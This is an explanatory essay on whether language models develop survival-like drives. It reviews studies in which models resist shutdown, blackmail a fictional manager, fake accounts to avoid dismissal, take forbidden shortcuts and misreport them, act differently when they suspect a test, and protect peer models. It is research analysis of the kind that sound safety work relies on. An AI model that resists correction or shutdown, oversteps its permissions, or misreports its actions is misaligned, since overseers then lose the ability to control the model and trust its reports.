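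These results count against Turner's 2022 prediction for language models, but not against his account of how reward works. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might please its grader because it values approval or to protect some other aim, and that their test doesn't show which. The models were also unfinished research versions, and safety training may weaken the tendency or only hide it.

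### Means that become ends

Animals can learn to work for things that have no value to them at first. In the 1930s, psychologists trained chimpanzees to work for tokens they could exchange for fruit. Psychologists call such tokens secondary reinforcers, because they gain their value from a more basic reward. The light in Schultz and colleagues' experiments with monkeys gained value in a similar way. A secondary reinforcer usually loses its value if the basic reward stops, but some human motives seem to outlast their origins, as when a miser goes on saving money he will never spend.

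In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a neural network might acquire aims of its own. Training searches for weights that score well. They argued that on hard and varied tasks, this search may find a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches through possible plans for the ones that best meet some internal objective. One reason is that a general planner can be more compact than a set of separate rules for every situation. The training algorithm scores only what the network does, so any internal objective that leads to good behaviour in training can persist.

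In one of their examples, designers train a robot to clean floors, and it ends up trying to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. This works well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust. But the robot may later discover that it can get more by sucking soil out of a plant pot.

They also explain why training might favour a subgoal over the final goal. A baby that cared only about having descendants would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances, whereas a baby that dislikes pain can avoid the injury without that calculation. A network might likewise do better by valuing a useful subgoal directly than by working out each time why it is useful. If staying in operation often helped a system finish its tasks, the system might come to value staying in operation for its own sake.

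Turner's account makes this easier to believe, because the REINFORCE formula doesn't distinguish means from ends. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward. On this account, though, a behaviour has to occur before training can strengthen it. If nothing ever threatens to stop a system during training, the system never acts successfully to keep itself running, so training can't reinforce that behaviour. Such reinforcement is more likely in long tasks on real computers, where a program may crash or run out of time.

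Nobody seems to have shown clearly that this has happened in a language model. CoinRun might be a simple case, since running to the right was a means of reaching the coin, but the program may never have had the coin as a goal. A good planner also has less need to store the value of a subgoal, because it can recalculate it when circumstances change. Robinson and Berridge's rats did something similar when they suddenly wanted salt.

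It would be hard to tell from a system's behaviour in training whether a subgoal had become an end in itself. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, points out that different motives can produce nearly identical behaviour in training and radically different behaviour afterwards. It also acknowledges that their model leaves out reflection. A system that can think about its own motives might decide to drop or keep one that no longer serves any purpose.

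### Selection among systems that last

Natural selection can occur without anyone choosing a reward, as long as things make imperfect copies of themselves and some kinds last longer or copy more than others. Boudry expects machines to start resisting shutdown only if they undergo this kind of selection.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, uses selection of this kind to produce a drive on purpose. A simulated "bacteria bot" moves around a dish with a moving source of food. A program with at most a few dozen adjustable numbers (20 in the main tests) controls the bot for a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When the program expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving program takes over the same bot. No program receives a reward or any information about how long it has left. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 of these bots in parallel for 100 lifetimes.

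In the first version of the dish, a rough guidance signal already pushed the bot towards the food. Shkolnikov had expected the programs to learn to steer, but selection favoured a constant backward push that used no senses. This kept the bot too slow to turn, and it settled just inside the feeding area.

In the second version, the guidance was out of date, so the trick no longer worked well. The programs evolved to steer by a signal showing the direction of the food. In three runs, the bots spent 68, 74 and 86 percent of their time near food, compared with about 40 percent for the best constant push. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the signal. Programs that had stopped evolving steered away from the food and spent less than 1 percent of their time near it, while those still evolving recovered in all three runs.

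The result fits Turner's point about evolution. Selection for lasting longer produced programs that followed a sign of food, even when it led them away from what kept them going. The programs had no wish to last, and with 20 numbers they could hardly have represented one. Shkolnikov says the experiment does not show self-preservation in any individual program. The experiment was also small. Nobody told the programs to seek food, but Shkolnikov wrote the rule that made food prolong their lives.

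Language models don't normally reproduce in this way. Developers choose which versions to keep, much as breeders do in Boudry's comparison with domestic animals. But breeding is also a form of selection. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that any trait that tends to get a model deployed, such as a tendency to make developers praise it, gains an advantage. Developers who try to keep only well-behaved models may therefore also keep some that behave well only when tested.

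### How a training reward differs from a hypothalamus

None of these routes needs a circuit like the ones for thirst or hunger. Imitation needs only text by people who have such circuits, and selection needs only copies that last for different lengths of time. The other two need a source of reward, and the reward function that supplies it does part of what the hypothalamus does. Like Byrnes's steering subsystem, it scores what happens, and learning then attaches value to things nobody specified.

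But a hypothalamus also drives behaviour from moment to moment. When Zimmerman and colleagues silenced the thirst cells of dehydrated mice, the mice stopped drinking. A language model's reward function normally runs only during training. Deleting it afterwards would not change the model's behaviour, because any tendencies that training produced are already in the weights.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that an animal's drives are limits to stay within, whereas engineers usually give a learning system one number to maximize. Suppose that a day of foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 2 percent risk of death, that a day of hiding brings neither, and that the animal must keep its average risk at or below 1 percent. Its best plan is to forage on half its days. A reward that counts food and subtracts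 a fixed penalty for risk can't make this plan score higher than both foraging every day and never foraging. If the penalty is less than 5 units of food per percentage point of risk, foraging every day scores highest, and if it is more, never foraging does. At exactly 5 units, all the plans score the same.

A drive that can be fully satisfied may also be easier for developers to manage. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares unintended AI preferences to human hunger, which evolution made powerful but which is now relatively cheap to satisfy. It suggests that developers could satisfy such preferences themselves, so that a system would not need to escape their control to get what it wants. This would work much less well for a system that always wanted a higher score.

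## Do language models act to preserve themselves?

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in many situations where the models could avoid being shut down or replaced. Some models did so in almost every run of one experiment and almost never in another. A survival drive might explain this behavior. A model might also avoid shutdown to finish its task, as Hinton and Russell would expect, or it might be acting out a familiar story in which a threatened machine fights back.

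These explanations predict different things. A model with a survival drive should resist shutdown even when it has no work left to do. A model that resists only to complete a task should stop resisting once the task is finished or cancelled. If a model is acting out a story, its behaviour should depend on how much the situation resembles fiction.

### Simulated agents that can starve

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested agents run by eight models in a simple simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents competing for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it dies when it runs out. It can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or attack another agent, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but included no instruction to survive.

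In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials.

In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through deadly poison. The researchers conclude that pretraining gives models survival-oriented habits.

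The models were not consistent enough for this to look like a general survival drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave away energy it needed to survive. Avoiding the poison may not have violated the spirit of the instructions, since agents that entered it got less than half as far as those on the safe path, presumably because it killed them.

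GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. But the published averages imply only six trials per condition, so this was a drop from five attacks to one.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown step and kept answering problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

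An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. In 2025 they tried a similar set-up with a clearer prompt that gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied every time. All three still complied when the researchers told them that they would be wiped and replaced, which should have provoked a survival drive if they had one. They also complied under the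 original instructions if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

That last result is good evidence that the models were trying to finish the maths. Schlatter and colleagues give the same explanation in their title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. The behaviour may still be harmful, because resisting shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. A clear instruction can outweigh a model's reason to resist without removing that reason, and users will not always think to give such an instruction.

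Thorstad finds the study less worrying. It covers a single task in which resistance did no real damage, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

### Blackmail and other scripted crises

The best-known experiments use more dramatic situations. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models by giving them harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email. The models then found out that the company planned to replace them, or that its aims had changed. In one scenario, the emails showed that the manager about to shut the model down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 percent for leading models.

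In another version, the replacement had the same goals as the model, so shutdown did not threaten the model's work. Most models still sometimes used blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. This is some of the best evidence for a survival drive, because the assigned task explains so little of the behavior. But a model that finds a secret affair, a deadline and a threat in the same inbox can easily tell how such a story usually continues, so it may be following the story rather than trying to survive.

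The instructions and information that testers give a model can contribute a lot to its apparent self-preservation, as Quanta Magazine's essay on AI horror stories shows. In a July 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it, and he said that it really didn't want to be shut down. The essay traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The testers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it company emails explaining that it was being shut down because the company had dropped this goal, and spelling out how it might copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4.

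The test shows that a model can work out that it must keep running to achieve a goal, and act on that reasoning. It provides little evidence of how often a model would do so without such forceful instructions.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary threat. It gave four models the role of a company's financial manager and warned them that they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. All four reported the accounts correctly in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, three faked a profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. Some also altered the underlying records. The models may have been trying to avoid dismissal, but human managers also hide losses to please a board, and comparing good years with bad ones can't separate the two motives.

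The same researchers then gave 20 models 1,000 written dilemmas, each with an ethical option that might lead to shutdown and a harmful option that would prevent it. The models had to write one answer for users to see and another as their hidden "inner thought". GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 percent of its public answers and 92.7 percent of its hidden ones.

Asking a model for a secret thought that differs from its public one comes close to asking it to play a villain, so this result is less alarming than it looks. A version of Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern, choosing harm in 25 percent of public answers and about 1 percent of hidden ones. The labels probably affected what the models wrote, since it is hard to believe that this model was secretly kinder than its public answers suggested.

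### Would a model recommend its own replacement?

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models gave inconsistent advice, rather than whether they behaved badly. They asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model considered 1,000 cases twice, once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of cases in which the model recommended against replacement when it was the existing system but in favour when it was the replacement. A model that considered only the scores and the cost of switching would have a rate near zero.

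The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40 percent. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. Models often invented risks and costs of switching when they were the existing system, and dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement.

A model could also have a high rate because it argues for whichever role it is given, without caring about its own survival. To test for this, the researchers had the models judge the same cases from an outsider's position. These verdicts were usually closer to the ones the models gave as the replacement, and the most biased models departed from them mainly when cast as the existing system. So the models generally favored themselves more as the existing system than as the replacement, though they could still have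 been playing the part of an employee defending a job.

Simple self-preservation also doesn't explain the results with real product names well. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, although either would have put it out of service. This looks more like a bias toward its own product family. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least biased model in the main test, accepted nearly every replacement at least half the time, including some with worse scores.

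### Ordinary work with a tempting shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to find out how often models misbehave without a dramatic script. They built seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that would usually help to get the work done. For example:

- An agent that has to fix a budget shortfall can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.
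- An agent that is analysing data on a machine due to be switched off can interfere with the shutdown to keep the machine running.
- An agent that answers support tickets can leave hidden notes for its own future sessions.

Agents learned about the shortcut and the rules from the files and tools on the computer; the prompt didn't mention the shortcut. Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program scored each run mainly by checking what had changed on the computer, so the score did not depend on the model's own account of what it did.

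Models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, each taking a shortcut in about 17 percent of its own runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

The rate of actual self-preservation was below 5.1 percent, because the total includes actions such as budget transfers, which do nothing to keep the agent running. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases: the budget, a software update that was supposed to pause for maintenance, and the machine due to be switched off. The hidden notes arguably come closest to self-preservation, but that task and three others together produced only 13 cases.

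The eight conditions help explain why models took shortcuts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the first and last rows below, and the other counts can be calculated from the differences and total they report.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
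| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Rules vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9 to 17.6 percent. Even then, models usually left the task unfinished. In one budget task with the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later.

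In the two rows where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, so they were not taking it for its own sake. These 18 of the 86 cases therefore broke no rule. Describing the stakes as higher made no difference, which counts against the idea that models were acting out a dramatic story, since a more dramatic prompt should have led to more of that behavior.

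The researchers also had other AI models read the records of all 86 cases. In 83, the records supported the conclusion that the agent took a shortcut to finish its task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rules. Two of the remaining three cases were apparently false alarms, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had declined to interfere with the machine's shutdown.

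Some agents misdescribed what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The researchers saw no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took a shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them to report problems instead of breaking the rules cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an official way to report that they were stuck.

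These results support the view that models break rules to finish tasks. But the tasks were short and had no real users, and every agent had a job to do, so the experiment was not designed to detect a wish to survive unrelated to that job.

### What newer models do when told to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Their team includes Elliott Thornley, who proved the theorem about shutdown buttons. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and observed its next response. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the message came from its real operator.

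Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in recordings of real developers' work. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 percent on any of the three. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B.

Models resisted far more often when they couldn't check the signature. On the second set of tasks, Qwen's resistance rate rose to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. Some of this may be sensible caution, since an agent that obeys every stop message is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in the data that agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one, and Qwen in none.

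Suspicion can't explain all the resistance, because some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. Many wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After a warning about its budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A wish to go on existing was not among the main categories of stated reasons, although about a tenth of responses fell into a mixed "other" category.

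Agents resisted least in all three settings when the message said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This is what one would expect if agents resist in order to finish their work. The comparison is imperfect because most of the other messages ordered the agent to terminate immediately, and this one did not.

### Does it matter if models suspect a test?

A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual because it expects people to judge it, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. Both seem to happen. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that in 89 percent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro disobeyed an advance instruction to allow shutdown, it had considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. By contrast, telling a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated lowered its self-preservation rate from 33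 to 20 percent in Migliarini and colleagues' test.

The problem of models recognising tests is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a recent model nearly always considered that it might be in a test. A model can consider this without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for earlier models, but gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

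An early result for a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task in which they could cheat, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. The work took only a few days and tested cheating rather than shutdown, but it gives a reason to doubt that low rates of resistance in shutdown tests will hold outside them.

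More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize as tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, though a model can suspect one without writing it down. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The recordings of real developers' work averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of genuine use, while the two sets of benchmark tasks averaged 0.95 and 0.98.

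An incident in July 2026 weakens the argument, sometimes made by critics of scripted experiments, that bad behaviour means little if the model thought it was in a simulation. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. The same reasoning applies to a model that blackmails a manager it believes to be fictional, although the July incident did not involve self-preservation.

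### A drive, a means or a story?

Task completion best explains the results of most experiments in which models did practical work. Resistance disappeared when the maths was finished and was lowest when the team had cancelled the programming task. Models also rarely took a shortcut that didn't help. A survival drive would not predict these results, though it could exist alongside a stronger wish to finish the task or obey instructions.

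Stories learned in training explain more of the behaviour in blackmail scenarios and written dilemmas, where models sometimes defended themselves when no task was at stake. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that nobody worries that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will try to avoid being switched off before it finishes a video. She thinks people suspect chatbots of a survival instinct because chatbots communicate in language. This is a good point about people's intuitions, but it doesn't settle what chatbots do, since a language model that can send emails can act on the stories it has learned.

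Models also sometimes protect each other, which is hard to explain as a drive for self-preservation. Yujin Potter and colleagues studied this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports two of their suggested explanations: the models may be copying the human tendency to protect loved ones and even strangers, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The first is close to the persona account of Marks and colleagues. If it is right, a model could pick up the human wish to survive in the same way, and whether it was acting out a story or had a drive-like disposition would depend on how consistently it acted to preserve itself.

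So far, the evidence for such consistency is weak. The same model can attack in one test and walk into poison in another, and adding one sentence of instruction often changes the result completely. But most of these experiments gave models a goal in the prompt, so they reveal little about goals a model might have acquired in training. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that their test would count an agent as perfectly compliant if it persuaded its operator never to send a stop request.

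## Are these tendencies drives in the sense that hunger is one?

When a language model resists shutdown, the cause could be a drive, a goal someone gave it, a habit from training, or a role it is playing. Researchers who study animals have a similar problem, since a rat can't explain why it presses a lever. They have found ways to tell a drive from a habit or a reflex, and some of these methods can be adapted to language models.

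### How researchers recognise a drive in an animal

One way to tell whether an animal is acting on a want or a habit is to change what it wants and leave its surroundings alone. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then used a drug that made some of them ill to give them a dislike of the pellets. He then tested all the rats with the lever but no pellets. Among the rats that now disliked the pellets, those that had earned 100 in training pressed much less than rats that still liked sugar. Those that had earned 500 kept pressing, so for them pressing had become a habit.

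Researchers can also satisfy the need. A mouse that has drunk enough ignores water until it needs more, whereas a pupil narrows every time light shines on it.

A third test is how much pain the animal will endure to reach a goal. Around 1930, Carl Warden and his colleagues at Columbia University put an electrified grid between a rat and something it might want, then counted how often the rat crossed. Mothers separated from their pups crossed most often, followed by thirsty rats crossing to water and hungry rats crossing to food.

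Finally, an animal with a drive should find new means to the same end. In another experiment from 1930, rats that had learned to swim through a maze to food still took the right route after the researcher put in a floor.

Language models do best on this last test. In the experiments on shutdown and shortcuts, some models that couldn't finish a task in the approved way found another way. But a chess program also finds new ways to reach checkmate, so flexibility is evidence of a goal rather than a drive, and the other tests are more informative.

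### Internal states that change what a model does

Neuroscientists switch hunger cells on and off to see how a mouse's behavior changes. Researchers can do something similar in a language model, called steering. For each token the model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a concept, then add or subtract that pattern while the model is running.

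Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions to get an "emotion vector". The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the "terrified" vector was more active when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when an otherwise identical message said 1,000.

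The researchers then steered the model in two tests. In one, it could blackmail a manager to avoid replacement. In the other, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than an honest program could, but could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test lists.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
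| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These pushes were small, about a twentieth of the typical size of the activations. The blackmail test used an early version of the model because the final version recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

This is good evidence that an internal state affects behaviour, but the state is less specific than hunger. Hunger makes a mouse seek food, whereas the "desperate" state made two unrelated kinds of misbehaviour more likely. It seems closer to stress, which makes people more likely to do something drastic without determining what they do. The effect isn't simply due to feeling bad, since steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

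The "desperate" vector also seems to have an off-signal. In one transcript, its activity rose as the model's programs failed their tests, then dropped when a program that cheated passed. In another, it rose when the model noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do, which is a little like an animal running low on energy. But Sofroniew and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how regularly this happens.

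Hunger also lasts while an animal is busy with something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state of this kind and did not find one. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about other things. It identified the emotion in 39 to 83 percent of similar dialogues, compared with 7 percent by guessing, but on ordinary documents it mostly picked out passages with no obvious emotion. The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the next few words. A model can work out the emotion again from earlier text, so it may not need to store it.

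The same vectors also represent the emotions of users and fictional characters. The philosopher Iwan Williams therefore suggests in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) that the vectors may be closer to beliefs about how a character feels than to the model's own feelings.

Williams also reviews an experiment by Han and colleagues that is more like a test of reward. They trained a small model to navigate a maze described in text, where stepping on one emoji brought a reward and stepping on another a penalty. The activations for the two outcomes pointed in nearly opposite directions. The same direction tracked right and wrong answers to maths questions, and pushing the model towards the "bad" end made it doubt its reasoning and refuse more requests. Pushing also worked in copies that had not been trained on the maze, so training had apparently linked the emojis to a signal that already existed. This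 resembles how a brain attaches an existing reward signal to a new cue, but Williams points out that a chess player can track how a game is going without feeling much about it.

### Will a model pay to avoid pain?

Animals will tolerate more extreme temperatures to get tastier food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted this kind of test for language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* In their game, the model is told to maximise its points, and it picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many. According to the prompt, picking 3 will also cause a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10, so the model can avoid the pain by giving up one point. In another version, picking 2 brings pleasure.

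Nine models played the game 50 times at each level. Without pain or pleasure, all of them picked 3 every time. With pain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ usually picked 3 when the rating was low and gave up the point once the rating passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level but almost never gave up a point for pleasure. Across all versions of the game, four of the nine models switched at a threshold at least once.

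Some results suggest that the models were reacting to the wording of the prompts. When the prompt described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play, and in one reply it wrote that it would not encourage self-harm, which looks like an effect of safety training.

The game is also a weak test of what a model will endure or give up. Warden's rats felt the shock, but the model receives no pain and gives up only a point in an invented game. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that a model might represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it.

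In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) repeated the game with a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B-it, and examined its activations. The model almost completely avoided the painful option, whatever the level, so it showed aversion but no trade-off. A simple classifier could perfectly distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts using activations from the first layers. But a classifier that only counted words also did fairly well, which makes this result less impressive.

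Steering gave a better idea of whether the model used this information. At one site in the network, the model favoured 2 over 3 by odds of about 3.5 to 1. A very strong push in the "pleasure" direction raised the odds to about 9 to 1, and an equally strong push towards "pain" lowered them to slightly below even. Small pushes did almost nothing, and in one layer the effect reversed. The model's representation of pain and pleasure therefore influenced its choice, but not by much.

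In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with things that could happen to a model. In five versions, picking 3 led to one of these penalties: less computing power, restricted abilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. Eight models played each version 550 times. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version showed what the researchers counted as a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

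This counts against a general survival drive, though not decisively. The meaning of deletion "ranked 4" out of 10 is unclear. A model with a very strong aversion to deletion might give up the point at every level, which would not show up as a trade-off either.

### Are models' preferences consistent?

A drive-like disposition has to be stable across situations, so a model that has one should make fairly consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, then looked for a single ranking that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

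*P* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average value of 2, *y* has an average value of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a circular preference in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems, and report cases in which a model valued itself above people.

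Critics have raised several objections to this conclusion. Anyone who chooses consistently can be described *as if* they were maximising a number, but Williams points out that this doesn't show that such a number exists inside them or causes their choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which tested open models, argues that several rankings predict the choices better than one does. The questions were also hypothetical, and a model that had learned to answer as one particular sort of person would answer consistently whether or not it would ever act on its answers.

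Steering experiments partly answer the objection about causes. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and steered it while it read the description of one of them. On average, an activity that would otherwise win half of its comparisons would win about 77 percent if Claude was steered towards "blissful" while reading about it. Steering towards "hostile" would reduce that half to 15 percent.

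*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger effect in Google's Gemma. Steering along a "preference vector" raised the rate at which the model chose a task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. But according to Williams, removing the vector hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, and the same method had no effect in a larger Qwen model. The preferences also changed with the persona the model adopted, as the persona account of Marks and colleagues would predict.

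A preference can be stable without being a drive. Someone can prefer blue to green all their life without feeling a need for blue that grows until they see some.

### Tests that nobody seems to have run

Hunger grows until eating relieves it, and researchers have studied this property of drives least in language models. A satiation test would repeatedly give a model a kind of task it prefers and check whether it starts choosing something else. A need could build up only within a conversation, because a model normally starts the next one with the same weights and no record of the last. Models do stop resisting shutdown once they finish a task, but the task then stays finished, while hunger returns a few hours after a meal.

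Ren and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of escape, a "stop button" experiment that Williams also reviews. They gave models a command for ending a conversation, and models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy. The link was much stronger in some models than in others. It could come from training, since a model that has learned to recognise inappropriate requests might both end such conversations and describe them negatively.

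None of the three main studies in Williams's review tested whether a model will act to change its own internal state, as a person with a headache does by taking a painkiller. They also didn't look for the biases that moods produce in animals. For example, an animal trained to approach one signal and avoid another is more likely to treat a signal in between as a warning when it is in a bad state. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a model to check whether the "desperate" vector has this effect.

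### Does a drive need a body?

Some researchers think none of these tests could show that a language model has a drive, because it has no body. Kingston Man and the neurologist Antonio Damasio set out this view in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A living body must keep variables such as temperature within certain limits or it dies, and they argue that an organism senses through its feelings how well it is doing this. In their view, a conventional machine has nothing comparable at stake, so its goals belong to the people who built it. They proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that the robots would have something of their own to protect.

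In a *Time* article that Keeling and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy similarly argue that hunger and pain arise from physiological states that a language model doesn't have.

It is hard to say what a language model would need to regulate. Its weights don't wear out with use, and a conversation that goes badly doesn't damage them. The remaining token budget is the best candidate, but running out of tokens only ends the session.

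Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects, so it doesn't matter what the system is made of. The experiments on AgRP neurons give them a good example, because stimulating these neurons with light made mice eat when their bodies didn't need food. If those mice were hungry, an animal can have an active drive without a bodily need at that moment.

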